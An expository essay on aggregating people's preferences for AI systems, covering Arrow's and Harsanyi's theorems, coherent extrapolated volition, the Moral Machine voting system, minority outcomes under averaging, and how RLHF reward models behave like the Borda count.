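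The last row of the table shows the difficulty that Wei Dai raised in reply to lukeprog. He wrote that few people think the main problem is a lack of information about strength of preference. Modern economists tend to use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which already include strength of preference and are derived from people's choices between gambles. Group 1's numbers mean that its members would be indifferent between getting Benefit for certain and taking a lottery with a 90% chance of Autonomy and a 10% chance of Candour. This determines where Benefit lies between the other two options, but not the zero point or the size of the unit. Group 3's utilities could just as well be 3, 0 and 30, since its members would accept and refuse the same gambles, but Candour would then win with a total of 31.

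Dai doubted that firing rates could settle the matter. A mind may represent its preferences on a particular scale, but he thought it morally indefensible to let that scale determine how much the person counts. Muehlhauser answered that he did not know how to solve the problem of combining scales. Scott Alexander, another commenter, worried that Muehlhauser's evidence was about what people want, when the proposal should start from what they approve of. A third, roystgnr, pointed out that someone able to modify her own mind could multiply all her utilities by 100, which would give her many more "votes" in the collective decision without changing any of her own decisions.

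### Why private scales bring Arrow back

Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility remains even when each group reports strength of preference on its own private scale. For example, if group 1 prefers Autonomy to Benefit by 1 point and group 2 prefers Benefit to Autonomy by 10, we can rescale the two leads to be equal, or make group 1's larger, because each group's unit is arbitrary. A procedure that must give the same answer after every such rescaling can use only how each group ranks the two options, not the size of its lead. If the procedure must also compare Autonomy and Benefit without using the utilities of other options, it satisfies Arrow's independence condition, and his theorem applies.

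With three options, some information survives rescaling. On any scale, group 1's utility for Benefit lies nine-tenths of the way from its utility for Candour to its utility for Autonomy. The economist Paul Samuelson nevertheless conjectured that Arrow's theorem would hold even if individuals and society expressed their preferences as von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, showed that the conjecture holds if the procedure must also be continuous, meaning that small changes in people's utilities never cause a sudden jump in the collective result, but fails without that requirement.

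The anonymous LessWrong post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) used this theorem against Muehlhauser and suggested that Arrow's result may be among the strongest objections to coherent extrapolated volition. The post mistakes the theorem's continuity condition for the one in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and so concludes that any AI that models people with their utilities runs into the impossibility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition is about how one person compares gambles, while Schmeidler and Kalai's additional condition is about the procedure that combines people's preferences. Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem also assumes that each person's scale is private.

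Qiaochu Yuan made this last point in the comments. Anyone who takes each person's numbers at face value can add them up, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. The problem then is *utility monsters*, people who get so much more utility from resources than everyone else that maximising the total means giving them almost everything. Another commenter, gwern, compared the incentive to become one with the incentive to stuff a ballot box.

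### Harsanyi's theorem

Yuan thought that the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem was more relevant than Arrow's. AlexMennen had already applied it to Yudkowsky's proposal in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. The theorem assumes that every person, and also the AI, has preferences among lotteries that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency requirements. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains two of these requirements. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to each of two prospects must not change which of them is better. And if three prospects are ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst must be better than the middle one, and another such gamble must be worse. The theorem's only other assumption is that if everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the AI.

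It follows that the AI's utility *W* is a weighted sum of the utilities *U*₁ to *U*ₙ of the *n* people, apart from a constant that affects no decision:

*W* = c₁U₁ + c₂U₂ + … + cₙUₙ + constant.

The proof assumes that the AI is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is, so its utility for a lottery can depend only on people's expected utilities from it. A fair coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of her two expected utilities and gives the AI the average of its own two, so averaging people's utilities also averages the AI's. A biased coin does the same with weighted averages. This can hold for every coin only if the AI's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

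AlexMennen argues that we should accept the result because an AI that follows any other rule may do something that everyone opposes. Suppose there are two people, Ann and Bob, and three options. The first is worth 0 to Ann and 4 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to each, and the third is worth 4 to Ann and 0 to Bob. The AI will have to choose either between the first and second options or between the second and third, with equal probability. If it always protects whoever would be worst off, it picks the second option in both cases, and each person gets 1. If it adds their utilities, it picks the first option in one case and the third in the other, so each person can expect 2 on average and both would prefer this AI.

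However, Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights, and in the three-group example they determine which option wins. Equal weights select Benefit. A weight of 3 for group 3 selects Candour, just as tripling that group's scale did. A weight of 10 for group 1 selects Autonomy, by 101 to 100. A weight of 1 for group 1 and 0 for the others also satisfies every assumption and makes group 1 a dictator, and AlexMennen notes that Harsanyi's original assumptions do not exclude negative weights. The theorem does not refute Arrow's, because it describes the form of the answer for one fixed set of individual preferences, whereas Arrow asked how the answer should change when the preferences do. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) proves a counterpart for many sets of preferences and records that Sen and others rejected Harsanyi's use of the original theorem as an argument for utilitarianism.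 A comment on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* summarises their objection, which is that nothing in the theorem connects these utilities to people's well-being. For example, group 1's 9 for Benefit may reflect a dislike of gambling more than a liking for Benefit.

The assumption that the AI should have consistent preferences among lotteries is also open to dispute, because it can conflict with fairness. One commenter on AlexMennen's post imagined six people who all want the same indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die seems fairer than handing it to one of them, but a weighted sum can never rate a lottery above the best of its outcomes. Dai gave a case where this could endanger an AI project. One party wants the universe turned into paperclips and the other wants staples. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. A coin toss by the AI would make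 both better off, but a definite choice would leave one party with nothing, giving it a reason to shut the project down beforehand. Another commenter proposed that the parties first agree on what each should expect to get, and then on a procedure, possibly with a coin toss, that delivers this and produces an AI with consistent preferences. Dai granted that this works technically, but replied that the parties would then have resolved the conflict themselves, and the AI would not embody their joint preferences.

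### Normalisation

The obvious remedy for arbitrary units is *normalisation*, which puts everybody's utilities on the same scale before adding them. The simplest version gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1. In the three-group example, the totals become 1.1 for Autonomy, 1.9 for Benefit and 1.1 for Candour. Tripling group 3's numbers no longer changes the totals, and neither does roystgnr's trick of multiplying one's own utilities by 100.

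But the standard scale depends on which options are on the list. If the developer withdraws Candour, group 1's two remaining utilities, 10 and 9, become 1 and 0. Group 3's also become 1 and 0, and group 2's become 0 and 1. Autonomy now beats Benefit by 2 to 1, although nobody has changed their mind about either. With only two options, normalised addition is the same as majority voting. If the developer normalises separately for each pair, the whole Condorcet cycle returns, but if it keeps the scale from the full list, the result for Autonomy and Benefit depends on how people feel about Candour. Two commenters on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yuan and Nisan, pointed out that this is how normalised sums violate Schmeidler and Kalai's version of independence.

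Like Mackie, Pearce (2021) criticises independence. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce joins many others in thinking the condition unfortunate, and blames the influence of logical positivism for Arrow's decision to impose it on ethical methods of aggregation. Yudkowsky said in the same comment thread that independence is often where theorems of this kind fail when one tries to do something morally sensible. Pearce's complaint is persuasive when the list of options is complete and nobody can tamper with it. It is weaker when a developer draws up the list, because without independence, someone who wants Benefit to beat Autonomy can bring that about by adding Candour, which has no prospect of winning.

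Different ways of normalising can also select different options. Yudkowsky suggested imagining an auction in which everybody has the same amount of money to spend. In a simple version, each group divides 100 points in proportion to how far it rates each option above its worst. If group 2 values Candour at 8 instead of 1, the 0-to-1 method selects Benefit, with 1.9 against 1.8 for Candour and 1.1 for Autonomy. Equal budgets select Candour, with about 135 points against 103 for Benefit and 62 for Autonomy, because group 3 puts nearly all its points on Candour while groups 1 and 2 split theirs between two options they like. Both methods treat the groups equally in some sense, and AlexMennen conceded that there is no objective way to define an unbiased normalisation.

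The deeper problem is that normalisation assumes how strongly people care instead of measuring it. Giving everyone a range from 0 to 1 treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to everybody. If group 2 cares intensely and the other groups hardly mind, the calculation erases the difference, which is the kind of information Sen wanted to bring back. Equal ranges are defensible as a rule of fairness, for much the same reason that each citizen gets one vote, but they have no support as a measurement of how much people care. Approval ballots, on which voters mark the options they accept, apply a cruder form of the same rule. Averaging the preferences that a computer has learned from different people raises the same question of scale.

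### Choices before the vote

Yudkowsky hoped to avoid giving the programmers a larger say than anyone else. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is unavoidable because society has no single aggregate view for an AI to discover. Before the process starts, the designers have to decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation), because each choice affects the aggregate.

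Yudkowsky would give standing to the humans now alive, who might later vote to include chimpanzees. Baum points out that about a quarter of living humans are under 15, that future generations could vastly outnumber us, and that AIs with standing could copy themselves until they outvoted everybody. Anyone left out at the beginning depends on the goodwill of those who were included, as women did when men voted on whether to enfranchise them. Counting only the living also gives people a reason to kill those who disagree with them. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum observes that such killings could shift the aggregate towards the killer's values, which an AI that follows everyone currently alive would then adopt.

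How preferences are measured can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The annual discount rates ranged from minus 6%, at which future gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which the future counts for nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from the methods the studies used. He also describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would also drive fast, while one that asked her how people ought to drive would save energy. Extrapolation is meant to resolve such conflicts, but designers must still decide how long it runs and whether people reflect alone or together. Yudkowsky chose to have people reflect together because he expected company to make them nicer. Baum replies that groups are also prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members.

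Baum uses the same cycle of A, B and C as the three-group example, and notes that Yudkowsky's comparison of a weak 60% with a strong 10% requires a way to compare strengths between people. He also raises a problem that no choice of scale solves. Some people hold values that they refuse to trade against anything, such as a right to drive as they please or a ban on serious pollution. On a scale of strength, these values are infinite and opposed. A designer can cap them, but that misrepresents the people who hold them. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover these people either, because someone who will not accept even the smallest risk to a sacred value has no ordinary von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

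Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote, and he acknowledged that different starting designs might lead to different stable outcomes. He argued that the programmers do not have to get the design right, because extrapolated humanity can rewrite it. That helps with mistakes that the first design lets people notice and correct, but much less with the weights. If group 3 starts with triple weight, it will also have triple weight in the decision about whether to change that.

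Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about alignment in general. They argue that combining people's views doesn't remove the moral choices but moves them, often to where they are hard to see. Seth Baum thinks the need for these choices weakens the case for deriving an AI's values from society and strengthens the case for choosing an ethical view in advance. The first claim is right if the appeal of deriving values from society was that designers could avoid ethics altogether. The second is less convincing, because a designer who writes the AI's values alone also makes a choice about standing, by giving it only to herself.

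## Averaging millions of moral judgments: the Moral Machine vote

The Moral Machine system has a formula for combining people's wishes, which Yudkowsky never gave, and its builders ran it on the answers of 1.3 million people. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a self-driving car follow society's opinion when choosing between the outcomes of an unavoidable crash. The group, based at Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned to public opinion because ethicists have argued about such choices for centuries without agreeing. They presented the system in 2018 as a proof of concept.

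### One set of weights from 1.3 million people

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose the outcome they prefer in 13 moral dilemmas per session. In each dilemma, a car's brakes have failed and it must kill one of two groups, for example pedestrians who include a female doctor and a cat, or passengers who include a girl and an elderly man. The dataset contains 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Chawla and colleagues later took their moral dilemmas from this website.

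Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the victims of each type (pregnant women, male athletes, dogs and so on), and the others give the total, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The system then works in three steps:

1. It fits 23 weights, β, to each respondent's choices. Her score for an outcome *x* is β·*x*, the sum of the outcome's numbers multiplied by her weights. Since people do not choose with perfect consistency, the model adds random noise to each score, and the probability that she prefers *x* to *z* is Φ(β·*x* − β·*z*). Φ is the normal distribution function, so a gap of 0 between the scores means 50%, a gap of 1 means 84% and a gap of 2 means 98%.
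2. It averages the weights of all respondents.
3. In a new dilemma, it scores every available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the highest. The car would do this only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter.

The second step is needed because a car about to crash has no time to run a million models. Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much this step distorts the result by comparing the averaged model's choice with the winner of a simulated election on 3,000 new dilemmas. To simulate an election, they drew respondents at random, generated a ranking from each respondent's own model and applied the Borda count. The averaged model's choice matched the election winner 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1% with ten.

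These figures show that the average summarizes the individual models well, but not whether those models describe people accurately. In a separate test on simulated voters with known weights, the method found the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% with 100. Fourteen answers cannot determine a voter's 23 weights, and Noothigattu and colleagues accept that this may be too few for accurate individual models. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, which assumes that everybody's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers also help to fit other people's models. This made predictions on the Moral Machine data more accurate.

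### Why the average cannot cycle

The averaged model gives each outcome a single numerical score, which is enough to rule out cycles in the system's decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues also wanted to show that the choice of voting rule does not matter, so they treated the averaged model as an electorate. The model's noise generates many different rankings, and they treated the probability of each ranking as the share of voters who hold it.

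Suppose outcome *x* has a higher averaged score than outcome *z*. Swapping the two in any ranking that puts *x* above *z* gives a second ranking, and under the noise model the first is always at least as common as the second. Now consider any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because it moved up on some ballots. Suppose this rule elected *z* and rejected *x*. Wherever the first ranking is more common than the second, we can swap *x* and *z* on the surplus ballots by moving *z* up and *x* down. These moves only help *z* and hurt *x*, so *z* must still win and *x* must still lose. But the electorate is now the original with *x* and *z* swapped, so a rule that treats all options alike must elect *x*. This contradiction shows that *x* wins or ties whenever *z* wins, so the outcome with the highest score is always among the winners.

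Many common rules meet these conditions, including the Borda count, plurality voting (which counts first places), and Copeland's rule (which counts head-to-head victories). Under the Borda count or Copeland's rule, removing a losing outcome also leaves the winner unchanged. Such an electorate could not produce the earlier profile of 23 voters, for which three voting methods chose three different priorities.

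The theorem is correct, but its model treats any departure from the average ranking as random error, whereas the groups in the three-group example differ from one another systematically. Suppose a developer fits the same kind of model to that example and finds that each group scores its first choice 2, its second 1 and its last 0. Each option's average score is then 1, so the averaged model predicts an even split on every pair. In the individual models, however, groups 1 and 3 each prefer Autonomy to Benefit with 84% probability and group 2 does so with 2%, which makes a majority of 57% for Autonomy. By the same calculation, 57% prefer Benefit to Candour and 57% prefer Candour to Autonomy. The individual models therefore still produce the cycle, but the averaged model does not show it.

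For the crash dilemmas, the average seems to hide few cycles, at least among the fitted models. With two outcomes the Borda count is a majority vote, so the 98.2% figure means that the averaged scores contradict the simulated majority on 1.8% of pairs. The scores always form a ranking, so they must contradict at least one of the three majorities in a cycle. At most about 5% of triples can therefore contain a cycle, if their pairs resemble the test dilemmas.

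In Arrow's terms, averaging respects unanimity and has no dictator, but it violates independence, as adding up utilities always does, because it uses the size of each person's score gaps as well as her ranking. It therefore needs a common scale, which the model gets by assuming that everybody's choices are equally noisy. A person who chooses *x* over *z* 98% of the time then has twice the score gap, and twice the influence on that pair, of someone who does so 84% of the time. The system in effect measures how much people care by how consistently they choose. That is hard to defend as a moral measure, because someone who applies a crude rule without much thought will seem to care more than someone torn between two terrible outcomes.

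Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several averaged models might summarise the public's preferences more accurately than a single one. They add that their theorem would then no longer apply, and they leave open how to combine the models. They also concede that the choice of features is contentious. Respondents could influence how much weight gender and profession received, but the researchers had already decided to include them.

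### How a minority fares

A cycle needs at least three points of view, but averaging can treat people badly even when there are only two, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). They divide the population into a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group sharing the same preferences, and represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The angle between the arrows measures disagreement. If the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction, groups whose arrows are 90° apart disagree about half of all pairs of outcomes, and groups 180° apart disagree about all of them.

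The system's arrow is the average of the two, weighted by group size. Among the disputed pairs, the share that the minority wins equals the angle between the system's arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the groups. For a minority of one third, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 32% |
| 90° | 50% | 30% |
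| 120° | 67% | 25% |
| 150° | 83% | 16% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its one-third share, and the least when the groups disagree most. Honest averaging is still better for the minority than majority voting, under which a united majority would win every dispute.

That advantage disappears if people misreport their preferences. Feffer and colleagues let each group report any arrow of length 1 and look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of reports from which neither group can gain by changing its own. Because the majority carries more weight, it can always find a report that makes the average point in exactly the direction it wants, whatever the minority reports. The majority would change its report if the average pointed anywhere else, so in every equilibrium the average matches the majority's true preferences and the minority loses every dispute.

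With a minority of one third and groups 120° apart, the minority reports an arrow at 90° to the majority's true one, the direction in which its report pulls the average hardest. The majority offsets this by reporting an arrow 30° to the other side of its true one, so the average matches the majority's true preferences. The minority's share of disputes falls from 25% to zero. Returning to a truthful report would not help the minority, because it would move the average another 6° away from the minority's true preferences.

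An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is smaller than

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)),

where α is the minority's share of the population. The subtracted angle is the furthest the minority can drag the average away from whatever the majority reports. For a minority of one third it is 30°, so the groups must be less than 150° apart. For a minority of 45% the limit is about 125°. Beyond the limit, each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's, and the result is unstable. This affects groups of similar size with nearly opposite views, for whom a settled outcome would matter most.

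Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members need not coordinate, as long as each knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. This is more plausible for a panel of thirty stakeholders than for 1.3 million website visitors, each of whom barely moves the average. Those visitors also had little reason to lie, since the website was meant to study how people judge, and nobody had told them that their answers would control a car. The assumption that every arrow has the same length ignores another way to cheat. The 2018 system gives larger weights to people who follow a rigid rule, so a respondent could gain influence by pretending to be more consistent than she is.

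One remedy is to replace the average with a median. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each weight separately. No individual can gain by misreporting, although a group acting together sometimes can. In the two-group case, however, the middle respondent belongs to the majority, so the majority wins every dispute even when everybody is honest. The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, does not generally remove the incentive to lie.

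Random dictatorship, the draw among voters described earlier, gives nobody a reason to lie, and under it a minority of one third wins one third of disputes on average. But it ignores everybody who is not drawn. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who analysed such lotteries in the 1970s, found them unattractive because they leave too much to chance, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that they suit momentous social decisions. Drawing a new person for every crash would at least prevent one respondent with unusual views from deciding for a whole fleet of cars.

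### Models that vote on people's behalf

The Moral Machine system is the largest example of *virtual democracy*, which *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) defines as learning a model of each person's preferences and applying a voting rule to the models' predictions. The paper notes that averaging the models is common but not essential. Each model can cast its own vote when there is more time to decide than in a car crash.

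*WeBuildAI* did this for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends donated food to food pantries and similar organisations. Any one donation could go to any of several hundred organisations. A few dozen people (donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff) compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as poverty rate, distance and the date of the last donation. When a donation arrives, a model built from each person's answers ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues report that many participants answered up to 100 questions, and that the models predicted comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process improved procedural fairness.

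Keeping the models separate preserves disagreement until the vote. A cycle like the one in the three-group example would show up as a tie, which staff could see and settle. The method again violates independence, since adding a pantry to the list can change which of two others ranks higher. Strategic voting also remains possible, and is easier to organise among a few dozen people. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* offers a reason to accept these drawbacks, namely that the Borda count is robust to errors in predicted preferences while rules that follow pairwise majorities are not.

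The other early system, described in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), is often put in the same category, although no models vote in it. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient, and derived one weight for each type from the pooled answers. The algorithm still matches as many patients as possible, and uses the weights only to choose between plans that match equally many. Giving each type one weight rules out cycles, just as giving each crash outcome one score does. Noothigattu and colleagues object that the weights reflect how often people prefer one type of patient, not how much benefit the transplant brings. If 90% of people would treat a young patient before an old one, the young patient's transplant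 is not necessarily worth nine times as much. Still, this is the most cautious of the three designs, because it uses public opinion only to break ties between plans that meet the medical goal equally well.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* applies a voting rule to a whole series of decisions instead of to each one separately, aiming to give minorities their share without a lottery. Its test on the Moral Machine data used one model per country as a voter, over 100 rounds with 100 possible outcomes each. The paper warns that its results do not show that such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

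### What averaging does to people's welfare

Feffer and colleagues count disputes won, regardless of the stakes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), co-written by Ariel Procaccia of the 2018 team, measures welfare instead. A person's welfare is how much better the system's choices are than coin tosses, according to that person's own fitted weights. If a weighted sum of features describes each person's preferences, and the weights are comparable between people, then always following the averaged weights maximizes total welfare. By this standard, the 2018 system used the right rule.

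Suppose the assistant faces each of the three pairs in the three-group example equally often and follows the majority every time. Each option then wins once and loses once, so by the same measure every group's gains and losses cancel exactly, however strong its preferences are. Majority rule in a cycle is therefore no better for anyone than tossing coins. Averaging can do better in total, but it can leave some people worse off than coin tosses would. In the earlier addition example, where the utilities totaled 11, 19 and 11, Benefit wins both its comparisons and the third pair is a tie. Relative to coin tosses, group 1 gains 4 points and group 2 gains 9.5, while group 3 loses 5.5.

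Such losses also appear in real data. Among 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, following the averaged weights left some worse off than coin tosses would have, and so did random dictatorship. The paper proposes a welfare floor, a minimum below which nobody may fall. The designer gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it, then maximises the weighted total as before. In the data, a small number of people needed this protection, and providing it made everybody else worse off. A floor therefore limits how far the majority's gains can justify an individual's loss, but the designer has to choose where to set it.

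Random dictatorship, which Feffer and colleagues found both honest and proportional, also has a price on this measure. The paper estimates how much of the best possible total welfare it gives up in four sets of human choices:

| Choices | Average winning margin, in percentage points | Welfare lost | Accuracy of individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
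| Food donation | 52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The kidney choices come from later surveys, not from the 289 workers. The lottery's loss is largest where opinion is most divided, because the person drawn is more likely to hold views that most others reject. People judging kidney patients and food donations mostly agreed about which features should count in a recipient's favour but differed over how much. On the Moral Machine, many also disagreed about whether a feature should count for or against someone. In theory the loss can approach 100% when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, but none of the four datasets fits that pattern.

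The last column of the table, which shows how often a person's fitted model predicted choices the researchers had held back, is a reason for caution about the Moral Machine figures. The Moral Machine models were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though these respondents had answered far more questions than the average visitor. Adding combinations of features made the predictions slightly worse. The researchers also estimated how much each person's participation helps or harms every other person, once from each half of the data. The two estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidney allocation but only 0.08 for the Moral Machine. Averaging such noisy models over a million people can still recover the general direction of opinion, but the models are a poor guide to which individuals the average harms.

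## One reward for many people: reinforcement learning from human feedback

The Moral Machine system fitted a model to each person and then averaged the models. Developers of language models usually skip the first step. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, labellers compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a single reward model on all their comparisons. Halpern and Micha point out that this makes labellers interchangeable. If the labellers hold different values, fitting the reward model amounts to a vote, although the developer may never have chosen a voting rule.

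### From comparisons to scores

The process has three steps. First, labellers see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Second, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*). The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. It says that the probability of a labeller preferring *y* to *z* depends only on the gap between their scores:

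P(*y* beats *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))).

A gap of 0 means a 50% probability, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimising a loss, the sum over all comparisons of log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's.

Third, the developer trains the language model to produce responses with higher scores without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Ideally, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β*r*(*y*)), where β controls how strongly training favours higher-scoring responses. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation*, this method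 implicitly combines people's preferences in the same way as training with a reward model.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose the developer has plenty of comparisons between evenly sampled pairs, and can give each response any score. If the model underestimates how often a response wins, raising its score slightly reduces the loss, and if it overestimates, lowering the score slightly does. At the best fit neither change helps, so each response's average predicted win rate against the whole pool equals its actual one. All responses face the same pool (counting a response against itself as a tie), so a response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher actual one. A response's average win rate is its Borda count on another scale, since both measure how many rivals it beats across all voters. The fitted scores therefore rank responses exactly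 as the Borda count does. Halpern and Micha trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on the same model before Bradley and Terry.

In the three-group example, each option wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other. All three have an average win rate of one half, so they get equal scores, and the model predicts an even split on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same proportions to show that no scores can match the data. A win rate of two-thirds requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. Autonomy would have to score 0.69 more than Benefit, Benefit 0.69 more than Candour, and Candour 0.69 more than Autonomy. Autonomy would then have to score about 2.08 more than itself, which is impossible.

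The reward model thus turns the cycle into indifference. With unlimited data, the options get equal scores and the third step changes nothing, so the assistant keeps the priorities it picked up in earlier training. If it put Autonomy first in 60% of its responses before this step, it will still do so afterwards. With a finite sample, one option will get a slightly higher score by chance, and a large β can turn that lead into a consistent habit. A second batch of labels from the same public might then produce an assistant with a different priority.

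### A majority that loses

Disagreement can distort the result even when there is no cycle. Suppose 55% of people rank the options Autonomy, Benefit, Candour and 45% rank them Benefit, Candour, Autonomy. Autonomy is the Condorcet winner, because it beats each of the others by 55% to 45%. The reward model nevertheless puts Benefit first:

| | Autonomy | Benefit | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals beaten head to head | 2 | 1 | 0 |
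| Borda points per person | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Fitted score (Autonomy set at 0) | 0 | 0.53 | −0.99 |

The gap of 0.53 implies that 63% of people prefer Benefit to Autonomy, when only 45% do. With β at 10, training would make Benefit about 200 times as common as Autonomy if the two had been equally common before. If the developer removes Candour from the list, Autonomy wins by 55% to 45%.

Independence fails here, as it did with the Borda count in the three-group example, because the order of Autonomy and Benefit also depends on Candour.

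Benefit is arguably the better compromise here, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank Autonomy last. Halpern and Micha describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over a narrower majority, and as marking down responses that divide people. They also give the usual criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. The argument for Benefit as a compromise depends on how people rank Candour, and in RLHF the evidence for that ranking depends on which responses labellers happen to see.

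Each candidate in an election appears once, but a language model generates the responses for comparison and may generate some kinds far more often than others. The Borda count weights each rival by how often it appears. In the 55/45 case, Benefit wins if Candour makes up more than 10% of the sampled responses, and Autonomy wins if it makes up less. Stanford warns that developers may also oversample long or controversial responses, with similar effects. Near-duplicates are a particular problem because a model can word the same answer in many ways, and each version counts as another rival. Conitzer and colleagues say that the Borda count "badly violates" *independence of clones*, the requirement that adding a near-copy of one option should not affect how the others fare. Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can satisfy a version of this requirement.

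Labellers who understand the system can exploit it. If the 55% falsely report that they prefer Candour to Benefit, Benefit falls to 0.90 points and Autonomy wins with 1.10. Ratings have a similar weakness. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a labeller thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If she reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to her own view. The median would be 6 either way.

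### What a single score leaves out

A method that the mathematician William Zwicker borrowed from electrical engineering shows exactly what the reward model discards. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, treats majority margins like currents in a circuit and splits them into two parts. Take the margins in a fixed direction round the circle: Autonomy over Benefit, Benefit over Candour, Candour over Autonomy. The *cyclic part* is their average, which is the same for every pair. The remainder is the *Borda part*, which depends only on the differences between the options' Borda counts. In percentage points, the 55/45 case splits as follows:

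| | Majority margin | Cyclic part | Borda part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy over Benefit | +10 | +33.3 | −23.3 |
| Benefit over Candour | +100 | +33.3 | +66.7 |
| Candour over Autonomy | −10 | +33.3 | −43.3 |

On the Borda part alone, Benefit leads Autonomy by 23.3 points. The cyclic part moves the margin 33.3 points toward Autonomy, so a majority prefers Autonomy to Benefit. The reward model's ranking depends only on the Borda part, so it puts Benefit first.

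In the three-group example, all three margins and the cyclic part are 33.3, and the Borda part is zero. The cyclic part is just as large as in the 55/45 case, where there is no Condorcet cycle. Zwicker explains this by applying the split to a single voter. Even one person's ranking has a cyclic part, but its Borda part is always large enough to prevent a cycle. When people's rankings are added together, the Borda parts may cancel out while the cyclic parts add up, and then a cycle appears.

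Ignoring the cyclic part is sensible if it comes from careless labelling. But the scores do not show whether it does. Suppose everybody found the three options equally good and chose at random. The scores would be equal, as in the three-group example, and even the average loss would be the same, because the model predicts 50% for every comparison in both cases. A developer could tell the two situations apart only by looking at the win rates for each pair. (Some training methods, which produce lotteries over responses, keep this information.)

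Dong and colleagues add that whether a cycle is visible depends on how the reward model represents responses. Before scoring a response, a reward model converts it into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and responses with the same embedding must get the same score. They measure how much worse a reward model predicts people's choices than a perfect predictor would, and divide this excess loss into two terms. *Embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same. *Agreement cost* arises because no single set of scores can match the preferences that remain visible.

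Suppose an embedding cannot distinguish Autonomy from Candour in the three-group example. Autonomy beats Benefit two to one and Benefit beats Candour two to one, so the merged option ties with Benefit and the cycle is hidden. The agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is about 0.057 per comparison. A richer embedding that separates all three options reduces the embedding loss to zero but reveals the cycle. The agreement cost then rises to 0.057, so the reward model predicts people's choices no better than before.

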